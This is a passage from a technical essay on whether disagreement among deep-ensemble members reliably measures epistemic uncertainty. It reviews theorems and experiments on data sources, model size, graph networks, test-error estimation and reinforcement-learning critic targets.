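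Some of the disagreement between seeds may also come from short training. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 15 passes through the data and reached 83% accuracy on average, while averaging the predictions of ten of them gave 89%. Jain and Bates suggest that training more ensemble members may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data, which is sensible because averaging over seeds cancels much of the variation between them. A high disagreement score therefore need not indicate a shortage of data. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) similarly count the link between randomness in a model's parameters and the reducibility of its predictive uncertainty as one of several "spurious associations" in the standard view.

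Rügamer shows that the posterior variance of a network's output still goes to zero even if the data determine only the network's outputs and not its weights. For networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units, Rügamer also finds that a deep ensemble's distribution over weights has the same form as the posterior in the limit of unlimited data. However, neither distribution has any output variance in that limit. An ensemble can match the posterior there and still have had far too little disagreement at every earlier stage, as the one-weight ensemble with different seeds did.

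The requirement that the model class contains the truth is harder to give up. Suppose the true relation is y = x² for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The best fit is the flat line y = 1/3. With more data, even ensemble members trained by Osband and colleagues' exact method converge on that line, so at x = 0 they all predict about 1/3, although the true value is 0. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, demonstrate the same failure on a classification problem in which the true probability varies both slowly and rapidly with the input. With a large training set, an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low even where it had failed to fit the rapid variation.

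### Data from the wrong place

In the examples so far, the data comes from the region where the predictions will be used. Young's June 2026 paper examines what happens when it doesn't. Suppose an ordinary coin is on a table and a trick coin, equally likely to have two heads or two tails, is in a sealed box. A single flip of the trick coin shows which kind it is, but even a million flips of the ordinary coin provide no information about it.

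Young's construction is the mathematical equivalent. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every label in region 0 is a fair coin flip regardless of J, and every label in region 1 equals J. All the training data comes from region 0, but the label to be predicted is in region 1. The uncertainty about that label is one bit (0.693 nats), and it is entirely epistemic because knowing J would determine the label. It stays at exactly one bit however much data is added from region 0.

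Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as whatever more training data would remove. In this case, that definition is inconsistent with mutual information, because it would count the whole bit as aleatoric even though one observation can remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that requires data from a different source.

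Now suppose the labels in region 1 are noisy and equal J only 90% of the time. Knowing J would then reduce the uncertainty about the next label by 0.368 nats. After k labels from region 1, this epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.6ᵏ nats, which is about 0.006 nats for ten labels. Labels from region 0 still don't reduce it at all.

Real data sources may occasionally reach region 1, in which case more data from the same source eventually helps, but the amount needed can be very large. If one training example in a million comes from region 1, the expected number of such examples in the first 780,000 is less than one, and Young's bound implies that at least 0.092 nats, a quarter of the original uncertainty, remains at that point.

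Young accepts that most practitioners who call epistemic uncertainty reducible would say they only mean that some kind of data would reduce it, but replies that their procedures often rely on the narrower meaning. For example, a system may respond to high uncertainty by drawing more examples from its usual source. This criticism seems right for such systems, but it is weaker against query-by-committee, which asks for the label of the input on which the members disagree. If that input lies in region 1, its label is the kind of data that helps.

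Young also proves that more data from the usual source can increase epistemic uncertainty. The expected reduction from a new observation Z is

I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

where I is mutual information, Y is the label to predict, and both terms take the existing data as given. The second term can be the larger one. Suppose J and Y are independent random bits and Z shows only whether they are equal. Before seeing Z, knowing J would not help to predict Y. After seeing Z, it would determine Y completely. Epistemic uncertainty about Y has therefore gone from zero to one bit, although the forecast for Y is still 50/50 and no worse than before.

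The effect also appeared in a less artificial problem, where two possible random functions had the same statistics in the training region but different statistics outside it. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the region rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. More data cannot increase total uncertainty on average, so a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty can rise when total uncertainty does not, as it did here.

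### Eight networks that agree on even odds

Young then tested an ensemble on the noisy two-region problem. Each of eight small networks received 12 random bits, representing labels from region 0, and estimated the probability that the region 1 label was 1. The hidden bit varied between tasks, and each training step used 256 new tasks. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after ten steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, a factor of about 660. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout.

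Disagreement fell because every network learned to answer 50%. The 12 input bits have nothing to do with J, so this is the best possible answer. Young's collapse theorem generalises the result. If one predictor is uniquely best and training brings every member close to it, disagreement goes to zero for any ensemble size, however much epistemic uncertainty remains.

An ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly would look quite different. Half of its members would act as if J were 0 and half as if it were 1:

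| Members' predictions in region 1 | Total uncertainty | Attributed to noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 10%, half 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| All 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both ensembles have the same total uncertainty, which is correct. The trained networks are not overconfident: across many tasks, events they forecast at 50% happen half the time. Their only error is to count ignorance about J as noise. Young's experiment is much less alarming than the five critics that all estimated 10 when the true value was 6, because anyone who acted on its total uncertainty would be suitably cautious.

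Whether the classification is even wrong depends on what data can be obtained. If nobody can ever observe region 1 within the current task, J is for practical purposes as random as a coin flip. If someone could observe it, the mistake matters. An agent that explores where its ensemble members disagree would ignore region 1, because its uncertainty there looks like irreducible noise.

The mistake also affects joint predictions of several labels. Two labels from region 1 agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, because both depend on the same J. Members that all predict 50% imply independent labels, which agree with probability 0.5. Dwaracherla and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. On synthetic classification problems with 100 input features, ensembles were no better than a single network at predicting one label at a time. At predicting ten labels jointly, an ordinary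 ensemble did better than a single network, and one with random prior draws did better still. In a simple linear decision problem, agents whose ensemble members had neither prior draws nor label noise chose far worse actions over time.

Johnson and colleagues use pairs of labels to recover the missing distinction. They train a model on two independent answers to the same question and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first answer won't help. If it does help, the model was missing something, and the size of the improvement gives the variance of the true probability around the model's forecast:

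p(y) × [p(y | first answer was y) − p(y)]

For Young's problem this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The square root is 0.4, which is the gap between the forecast of 50% and the true probability of 10% or 90%. A single well-calibrated network could therefore estimate the uncertainty that disagreement among eight networks did not reveal, but its training data would need two labels from region 1 for each task.

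Total uncertainty remains correct, but this helps little with critics, because a typical critic outputs a single number, its estimate of the average future reward, and no estimate of noise. If the region 1 label were a reward, critics trained across many tasks would all output 0.5. Their variance would be close to zero, and nothing else in their output would show that the true average is either 0.1 or 0.9.

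### How far the collapse theorem reaches

The networks in Young's experiment trained on up to 7.7 million tasks, each with a label from region 1. They had no such label for the task they were predicting, but the training tasks gave ample evidence of how often the label is 1. Their disagreement fell because they learned that frequency. The theorem applies to predictors like these, which train on many datasets so they can make predictions from a new one without further training.

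An ordinary ensemble trains once, on one dataset. In the two-region problem it would never receive a label from region 1, so nothing would train its members to answer 50% there. The two-weight model from the previous section shows what could happen instead. If region 0 is the input (1, 0) and region 1 is (0, 1), training on region 0 leaves the variance in region 1 at α², the square of the initialisation scale. More data from region 0 doesn't change this variance, but a single example from region 1 removes it. This is how the ensemble should behave, although the engineer's choice of α still determines the size of its disagreement.

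Young presents the two cases as the ends of a range, with practical ensembles in between. Disagreement vanishes when training completely determines the prediction, and reflects the initial weights when training leaves it undetermined. This seems a fair account of what the two theorems establish, but they do not show where a given deep ensemble lies on the range. An ordinary ensemble trained on region 0 might keep too much or too little disagreement in region 1, depending on the architecture and training method.

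Some evidence suggests that ordinary ensembles can collapse too. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about connected items, such as sensors along a road, by combining information from neighbouring items. Independently initialised members converged to very similar predictions. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs and errors grew, the ensemble improved the probability score by less than 3%. On one dataset, a different type of model with much higher epistemic uncertainty scored better, which suggests that the networks' agreement was unjustified. The likely cause is that smoothing information across neighbours limits how much the members can differ, so Young's theorem isn't needed to explain the collapse.

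### More data and different data

Convergence at an input is evidence of learning there only if the ensemble members start with a range of plausible answers and the range narrows only through evidence against some of them. Guarantees of this kind exist for the linear model with prior draws and label noise. Weight decay breaks the condition because it pulls members together where there is no data. Training that leads every member to the same 50% forecast also breaks it.

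The model must also be able to represent the true relation, at least approximately, and the labels must not share a bias that would pull every member towards the same wrong answer. Finally, the new data must be informative about the input in question, either because they come from the same region or because the model correctly captures how their region relates to the input's.

The last condition is where the difference between more data and different data matters. Take the two-weight model again, with prior and noise variances of 1, and train its members by Osband and colleagues' method. The query is (0.6, 0.8), so its variance is 0.36 times the variance of the first weight plus 0.64 times that of the second:

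| Training data | Variance at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|
| 1 example at (1, 0) | 0.82 |
| 99 examples at (1, 0) | 0.644 |
| 99 examples at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1) | 0.324 |

The 98 extra examples at (1, 0) reduce the variance by 0.176, which reflects real learning about the first weight. But no number of such examples can bring the variance below 0.64. One example at (0, 1) then reduces it by 0.32, almost twice as much as the 98 combined.

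A curve that levels off above zero is therefore a reason to look for a different source of data. It doesn't prove that one is needed, because slow learning can look equally flat over a limited range, as Young notes.

The level at which the curve flattens also depends much more on the engineer's assumptions than the fall does. If the assumed prior variance were 100 instead of 1, the first weight's variance after 99 examples would hardly change, from 0.01 to 0.0101, but the floor at the query would rise from 0.64 to 64. The members' disagreement reflects the engineer's assumptions until there is enough relevant data to outweigh them.

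## What measurements show about disagreement, data and model size

The guarantees for linear models and posterior samples don't cover how disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble changes as its training data grows. Several groups have measured this, mostly on image classification. Disagreement usually falls with more data, but it often falls with larger networks too, and on some tasks the members hardly disagree. Disagreement is still fairly good at picking out errors.

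### Adding training data

The most direct test comes from Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and objects in photographs (CIFAR-10). They increased the training set from 0.5% of the available data to all of it, keeping all earlier examples at each step. They repeated this for five network sizes, from 128 and 64 units in the two hidden layers to 2,048 and 1,024, and averaged the mutual information over the test images each time.

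They expected disagreement to fall with each increase in data and rise with each increase in width. The table shows how often each happened. The last column is a ranking score, the chance that disagreement was higher on a misclassified image than on a correctly classified one, averaged over all data sizes and widths.

| Dataset | More data lowered disagreement | Greater width raised disagreement | Ranking of errors |
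|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| SVHN | 88% | 17% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 15% | 75% |

On CIFAR-10, more data lowered disagreement in only 25 of 60 steps. That count gives a tiny rise the same weight as a large fall, but the result still clearly fails the test that disagreement should shrink as data is added. Fellaji and colleagues noticed that several of the methods they tried had unusually low disagreement when there were very few training examples, which left little room for it to fall. They attribute this mostly to the way training was regularised.

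The same ensembles ranked errors better than chance on all three datasets, including CIFAR-10. Fellaji and colleagues designed a modified loss to keep ensemble members disagreeing. Ensembles trained with it met both of the researchers' expectations in at least 96% of steps, but they ranked errors slightly worse than the ordinary ensembles on every dataset.

Fellaji and colleagues also prove that for an exact posterior, new data can't raise mutual information on average, provided that the labels are independent once the weights are known. (Young's examples of rising uncertainty break that condition.) They conclude that the ensembles must approximate the posterior poorly, which is probably true. But the proof averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If those predictions are wrong, labels that the model gave low probability could raise mutual information even for an exact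 posterior.

Larger image networks behave more regularly. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of five and ten networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10. Disagreement followed a power law, so each doubling of the data changed it by about the same factor. They found similar laws for networks that produce varied predictions through dropout, but when they combined dropout with an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the error surface, disagreement rose as the data grew. The CIFAR-10 experiments started at 25% of the data, so they would have missed any unusual behaviour on very small training sets.

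In other cases, disagreement levels off as the training set grows. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the epistemic uncertainty of a wind-power forecasting ensemble fell more slowly once the training set reached about 30% of the full data. The proposed reason is that a random sample of that size already represents the whole dataset. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models to predict text one character at a time. Beyond an early phase, up to about 25 bytes of text per weight, more data barely changed the models' disagreement.

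Disagreement can also disappear without new data. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, trained ensembles of 100 members that share every layer except the last. In some runs, the members differed at first but became nearly identical as training continued on the same images.

### Should a larger model be more uncertain?

Greater width nearly always reduced disagreement in Fellaji and colleagues' experiments. They call this a paradox, because a larger model has more ways to fit the same data and so should be less sure which is right. Their example is Bayesian linear regression. With k uncorrelated inputs, n training examples, a prior variance of σ₀² for each weight and a noise variance of σ², the average epistemic variance is

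k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

If both variances are 1 and there are 99 examples, this is 0.1 for ten weights and 0.2 for twenty.

The formula keeps the prior for each weight fixed, so doubling the number of weights also doubles the variance before training. In neural networks, engineers usually give wider layers smaller initial weights, which keeps the initial outputs about the same size. Doing the same in the linear model, with σ₀² = 1/k, gives a variance of 0.09 for ten weights, 0.17 for twenty and 0.91 for a thousand. The variance still grows with the number of weights, but it can never exceed its untrained value of 1. Fellaji and colleagues' principle also requires the smaller model to be a restricted version of the larger one, with the same prior on the weights they share. Networks whose initial weights shrink with width don't meet that requirement.

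Rosso and colleagues point out that extra units may also be redundant and add no new hypotheses. In their own measurements, disagreement grew with the size of residual networks (a standard design for images) under one approximate Bayesian method but not under dropout, and it fell with size in vision transformers.

A more basic objection is that a small model may be unable to represent the truth, and a larger one removes some of that error. If epistemic uncertainty includes everything the model fails to capture, it should fall with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from this view. They subtract an estimate of the text's inherent unpredictability from a language model's average loss, then split the remainder in two. The "visible" part is the improvement from pooling the ensemble members' predictions, which depends on their disagreement. The "invisible" part is the error of the pooled prediction,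 including any error the members share.

Across 72 comparisons of public models and 35 of the study's own settings, the part of the error visible as disagreement shrank slowly as models grew. In one family, where models of the same size differed only in seed, disagreement was proportional to N^(−0.162), where N is the number of weights, and the remaining error was proportional to N^(−0.240). Making these models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the error. The exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is.

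Fellaji and colleagues' premise therefore seems too strong as a general rule. It holds for a model that can already represent the truth and whose prior on each weight stays fixed. In other cases, if disagreement falls as the model grows, that is a problem only if the errors don't fall too.

### Averages inside a large network

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes how disagreement could fall without the networks learning anything more. Suppose someone trains many networks, divides them into groups of M, and treats each group's average prediction as one member of a new ensemble. If the individual networks' predictions have variance v, the group averages have variance v/M, so their disagreement approaches zero as the groups grow.

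For example, suppose the networks' probabilities for one of two classes average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Jain and Bates's large-sample formula gives a mutual information of about 0.08 nats. Averages over groups of 16 networks have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and their mutual information is about 0.005. The rest of the disagreement is now inside the groups:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

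In this example, 0.08 = 0.005 + 0.075. A person who sees only the group averages would find an uncertainty of 0.005, a sixteenth of the original, even though nobody has learned anything.

Kirsch demonstrated this by fitting small networks to four noisy points from a sine curve. With ten groups of 1 to 64 networks each, disagreement between the groups shrank as they grew, even far from the four points. Kirsch also divided 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of equal size, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less about pictures of house numbers, and their disagreement was a worse way to distinguish these from familiar pictures. Part of the fall in disagreement comes from comparing fewer groups, since the measured variance of two random values is on average only half the true variance. Going from 24 single networks to two groups should cut the measured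 variance by a factor of 23, and averaging within groups accounts for a factor of 12.

The hypothesis is that a single wide network behaves similarly. Each layer adds up contributions from many units, so the network may act as an average over many smaller networks within it. Ten wide networks would then be like the averages of ten large groups, which hide most of the variety within each group.

Kirsch's experiments on MNIST fit this idea. As the networks got wider, their mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gap in average uncertainty between digits and clothing also narrowed, yet disagreement became slightly better at separating the two. A fixed threshold chosen for narrow networks would therefore fail on wide ones, but sorting images by disagreement would still work.

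Kirsch then searched one very wide network for hidden members, looking for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the training digits well and differed from one another as much as possible. The ten extracted networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. This is suggestive, but the search rewarded difference, so it was likely to find some. That level of disagreement was also easy to match, because full-width networks had already lost much of their disagreement. The extracted ensemble's total uncertainty was worse at detecting clothing than the total uncertainty of the single network it came from. Kirsch accepts that the results don't establish the mechanism.

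Kirsch's link to the neural tangent kernel is weaker. Kirsch writes that infinitely wide networks reach identical predictions from any random start, but in He and colleagues' formula a term from each network's initial function remains. That term vanishes only when the output is divided by the number of units instead of its square root, so the hypothesis may not hold for all wide networks.

### Graph networks that barely disagree

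Ensembles can disagree too little even when they are not especially large. In one task in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, neural networks estimate traffic speeds at points on a road network from readings at other points. Each neural network outputs an average and a variance. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when a forecast gives high probability to the true speed and high when it is confidently wrong. The constant guess used for comparison predicts the same normal distribution everywhere, fitted to the training speeds.

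| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant guess but was severely overconfident. The score difference of 1.02 means that it gave the true speeds about 2.8 times less probability density, on geometric average, than the constant guess did. A single network was already overconfident, and using five should have corrected this because they would disagree where they had no readings. Instead, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at the points with readings.

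On six other datasets, ensembles beat the constant guess but gained little over a single network. In classification, they gave the true labels less than 1% more probability, compared with roughly 20% in well-known studies of image recognition. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five.

Most of even this small gain came from averaging out random errors in the predictions, not from disagreement. In the regression tasks, the researchers combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen member, which leaves out the disagreement. On two of the three datasets, the score hardly changed. In classification, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum possible value. In regression, the variance between members was well below the noise variance the members predicted,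 whereas an earlier study in computer vision had found it about five times as large.

Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, so the members had learned different weights that compute nearly the same function.

The proposed explanation is that the smoothing across neighbours mentioned earlier keeps predictions from changing much from one point to the next. Because all members also fit the known readings, each member's deviation from the ensemble average is zero at those points and changes little between neighbours, so it stays small.

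Take three road sensors in a row, where the outer two read 60 and 62 and the members must predict the middle value x. A standard measure of roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbours:

(x − 60)² + (62 − x)² = 2(x − 61)² + 2

The smoothest choice is x = 61, with a roughness of 2. If the members' average roughness is at most 2.5, the average of (x − 61)² is at most 0.25, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5. If the average roughness could reach 20, the standard deviation could be at most 3. The general theorem likewise says that total variance is at most the roughness allowed above the minimum, divided by a number that is small when some points are poorly connected to the known ones.

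This limits how far the members can disagree, but they can still all be far off. If a traffic jam at the middle sensor cuts the true speed to 20, members that all predict about 61 are all off by about 41. The explanation also fits the dataset with the largest gain, where neighbouring points often have different values and a good model can't be very smooth. But it is incomplete, because the Bayesian network in the table uses the same kind of smoothing and did much better.

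### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

The best evidence that disagreement tracks error comes from whole test sets. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks on the same data and counted how often the two chose different labels for new images. If each network is wrong on a third of the images, the pair could disagree on anywhere from none to two thirds of them. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. When the networks were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and differed only in their initial weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7%. The match held across changes in width, depth and batch size. Measuring disagreement also required no labels for the new images.

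Their explanation relies on calibration. Suppose that, of all the images that 80% of training runs would label "dog" and 20% "cat", 80% really are dogs. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A random run is wrong on 20% of the dogs and 80% of the cats, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. If the same holds at every level of agreement, disagreement equals error over the whole test set.

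Disagreement equals error only on average, so the equality can hide errors that all runs share. Suppose there are two classes and every run gives the same wrong label to ten images, which adds ten errors but no disagreement. On an image that 80% of runs get right, the disagreement rate is 0.32 and the error rate is 0.2, so about 83 such images would make the averages equal again. The estimated error for the whole set is then correct, but disagreement doesn't identify the ten images that every run gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues confirm that real networks have many images of both kinds.

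Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular in practice. Relying on the equality requires checking calibration on the new images, which takes labels, and those labels would reveal the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and worse again on images from another source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, even though the calibration that was supposed to explain this relationship had worsened.

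They also point out that this disagreement rate measures total uncertainty. It uses only each network's top label and leaves out how uncertain the network was. If a label is a coin flip and each run picks a side at random, two runs disagree half the time and each is wrong half the time. The disagreement rate then equals the error rate, although no amount of data would reduce the error.

The relationship between disagreement and error often holds when the test images differ in type from the training images. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. Two of the three exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches.

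*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when many networks' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall on a straight line. When they do, the networks' rates of agreement fall on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so one can estimate the line from unlabelled images and use it to predict accuracy on the new data. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), estimates based on agreement had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.926 on artistic versions of ImageNet objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. Calibration was much worse on the cells, so good ranking evidently doesn't require good calibration.

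These results are strong, but they concern average accuracy over thousands of inputs. A labelling system or an exploring agent depends on the estimate for each individual input, and when all the ensemble members make the same mistake on one input, good predictions on others don't offset it.

### What a larger single network can replace

Disagreement may be informative and still add little to what one network could provide. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested ensembles on familiar images and on unfamiliar images of the same classes from other sources. Members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were also less certain about them. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement was almost identical for familiar and unfamiliar ones, differing by a few percentage points at most.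 Exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on unfamiliar inputs in such a comparison, so Abe and colleagues warn against treating ensemble members as posterior samples.

For one common score, disagreement equals the expected gain from averaging the members' predictions. They compared this gain, image by image, with the gain from replacing a single network with a larger one about as accurate as the ensemble. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected version of it. This suggests that disagreement largely marks the images a larger network would handle better, so some of it would reflect limited capacity rather than missing data. Ensembles also did no better on unfamiliar images than single networks that performed equally well on familiar ones.

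A later study, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), examined more than 1,000 ensembles and found that the best ones consisted of powerful networks that disagreed relatively little. Forcing large networks to disagree more made the ensemble's predictions worse. Strong networks can therefore disagree little simply because they are usually right.

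Abe and colleagues' first result may not extend to inputs unlike anything in training, because their unfamiliar images all belonged to classes the networks were trained on. The result also depends on being able to read each member's uncertainty from the probabilities it outputs, and a typical critic doesn't output probabilities.

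## How disagreement passes through a critic's training targets

A critic's training targets include its own estimates, unlike an image classifier's labels, which come from outside the network. If critics disagree about the value of a state, they should also disagree about the earlier states that lead to it. This depends largely on whether each critic trains towards its own estimate of the next state's value or all of them train towards a combined estimate.

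### How a gap of 4 becomes 3.6 or 0

Suppose two critics value the next state at 8 and 12, the reward for reaching it is 0 and the discount is 0.9. With independent targets, one critic trains towards 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the other towards 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The gap of 4 at the next state becomes 3.6 at the current one, and is still about 1.4 ten steps before the next state.

With shared targets, both critics train towards the same number, which is 7.2 if the target uses the minimum of the two estimates and 9 if it uses their average. Either way, the critics stop disagreeing about the current state, although neither has learned anything about the next state. Using the minimum keeps the estimate low, so an agent may still act cautiously. But the critic variance in the current state would be zero, and someone who checked it might conclude that the critics had learned that state's value.

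In the 2021 workshop version of their paper, Ghasemipour and colleagues set up a task where it matters whether critics share targets. An agent moves along a line from −1 to 1, always stepping 0.1 to the right, and earns rewards near the right-hand end. The training data contains no steps that touch the middle third of the line. There is plenty of data on single steps from −0.6, but the value of being there still depends on what happens in the gap. Disagreement at the edge of the gap can spread back to −0.6 if each critic has its own targets, but it stops at the edge if the critics share them.

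Independent targets pass on existing disagreement without creating any. If the next state only leads back to itself and the data covers it, each round of updates shrinks the gap between critics to 90% of its size, so a gap of 4 falls to 0.4 after 22 rounds. The gap should shrink in this case because the data determines the value. Disagreement lasts only where it has a continuing source, such as a next action that the data doesn't cover or random noise added by the engineer to each critic's rewards.

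### Osband's Lemma 2

Osband and colleagues prove the general version of the shared-target problem as Lemma 2 of their 2018 paper. Let Y be the value of the later state, about which the agent is uncertain, with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y². The agent describes its belief about the earlier state by a random X with mean μ and variance σ², and chooses μ and σ to minimise the expected squared difference. If X and Y are statistically independent, that is

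E(X − Y)² = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

The agent's choices don't affect the last term. The other two are smallest when μ = μ_Y and σ = 0, so the earlier state gets the right average and no uncertainty. The two critics would likewise stop disagreeing if each trained, at every step, towards 7.2 or 10.8 picked at random, because both would settle on 9.

Targets are called independent when each critic trains only on its own target, but this training makes X and Y statistically dependent, because a critic that values the later state highly also values the earlier one highly. The lemma describes what happens without independent targets. With them, the formula gains a term −2 Cov(X, Y), and if there is no reward or discount, the error reaches zero when X equals Y, so that X has all of Y's variance. Osband and colleagues recommend independent targets for this reason.

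The lemma involves no neural networks and no decisions, so a better network wouldn't help. According to Osband and colleagues, most methods that had applied variational inference (a common way to approximate a posterior) to reinforcement learning used exactly this loss.

### How much uncertainty should arrive

If every critic keeps training on its own moving target, it isn't obvious that the spread of their estimates ever settles down. van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, prove that it does under fairly general conditions. They treat one round of training as an operation on a whole distribution of value estimates:

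new Q = B(Q) + ε

Q is a draw from the current distribution, and B is the usual target calculation, which adds the reward to the discounted next value. The noise ε represents what the data leaves unknown locally. Each round multiplies the distance between any two starting distributions by at most γ, so the process converges to the same final distribution wherever it starts. If the agent's policy is fixed and the noise averages zero, the mean of that distribution is the value that ordinary training would find.

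The initial disagreement therefore fades, and the final spread comes from ε. For a single state that leads back to itself, their covariance formula reduces to

variance = σ² / (1 − γ²)

where σ² is the variance of ε. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the standard deviation is 2.3. If a large ensemble trained towards its shared average instead, only the local noise would remain and the standard deviation would be 1.

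Even 2.3 can be far too small. Suppose the agent is unsure about the reward r in that state, with a standard deviation of 1, but the reward is the same on every visit. The state is then worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, so the standard deviation of its value should be 10. The formula gives 2.3 because it assumes new noise in each round, which makes errors on successive visits unrelated, so they partly cancel. Critics that each keep one noisy copy of the rewards throughout training would have a standard deviation of 10. The two methods give the same result if the agent never returns to a state and its errors in different states are unrelated. The theorem therefore guarantees that the spread converges, but not to the right size.

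Independent targets can also move all the critics in the same direction. When each critic's target uses the action that critic rates highest, the critic tends to pick actions it has overrated. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the higher estimate averages 0.56. In small test problems, van der Vaart and colleagues found that the overestimate grew in proportion to the noise. The overestimate vanished when they chose the action with one draw from the distribution and valued it with another.

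### How shared caution can become optimism

Ghasemipour and colleagues compare independent and shared targets for agents that learn from a fixed record. These agents judge an action by the mean of the critics' estimates minus their standard deviation, known as a lower confidence bound. The two rules differ in where the caution enters:

independent: yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

shared: y = r + γ(mean of Q(s′, a′) − standard deviation of Q(s′, a′))

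Under the independent rule, the deduction happens only when the agent evaluates an action. Under the shared rule, it also happens inside every target.

For very wide networks, one can calculate what each rule subtracts in the end. Let X be the state-action pairs in the data and X′ the pairs that follow them, each made up of a next state and the action the agent would take there. After each round of fitting, critic i's estimates for the following pairs are

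Qᵢ(X′) = C yᵢ + eᵢ

The matrix C = Θ(X′, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ describes how strongly each fitted target affects each estimate. The term eᵢ is the leftover part of the critic's initial random function. Applying the formula again and again gives the total deduction:

independent: standard deviation of [(1 + γC + γ²C² + …) eᵢ]

shared: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) × [standard deviation of eᵢ]

The independent rule carries each critic's leftover back through the data and then takes the standard deviation across critics, while the shared rule takes the standard deviation first and carries that back. The independent rule never raises an estimate, because the standard deviation it subtracts can't be negative. The shared rule can raise one, because C can contain negative numbers when raising the label at one input lowers the output at another.

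A linear model with four weights is enough to produce this. Let every weight start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let all rewards be 0 and let the discount be 0.9. The data contains two transitions:

| Transition | Input | Following input |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The data never trains the fourth weight, so the critics' estimates after transition B have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared rule makes B's target 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9, and all critics learn a second weight of −0.9. At the input that follows A, this weight contributes −0.8 × −0.9 = 0.72. The untrained third weight adds a standard deviation of 0.6, so the cautious estimate is 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12, which is above the true value of 0. With independent targets, each critic's second weight is 0.9 times its own fourth weight. The critics' estimates after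 A then have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.94, so the cautious estimate is −0.94.

When the entries of C are positive, the shared rule tends to err the other way. For example, if four uncorrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, add up along a path with no discounting, their sum has a standard deviation of 2, but adding their standard deviations gives 4. The same rule can therefore give estimates that are too cautious for some actions and too bold for others.

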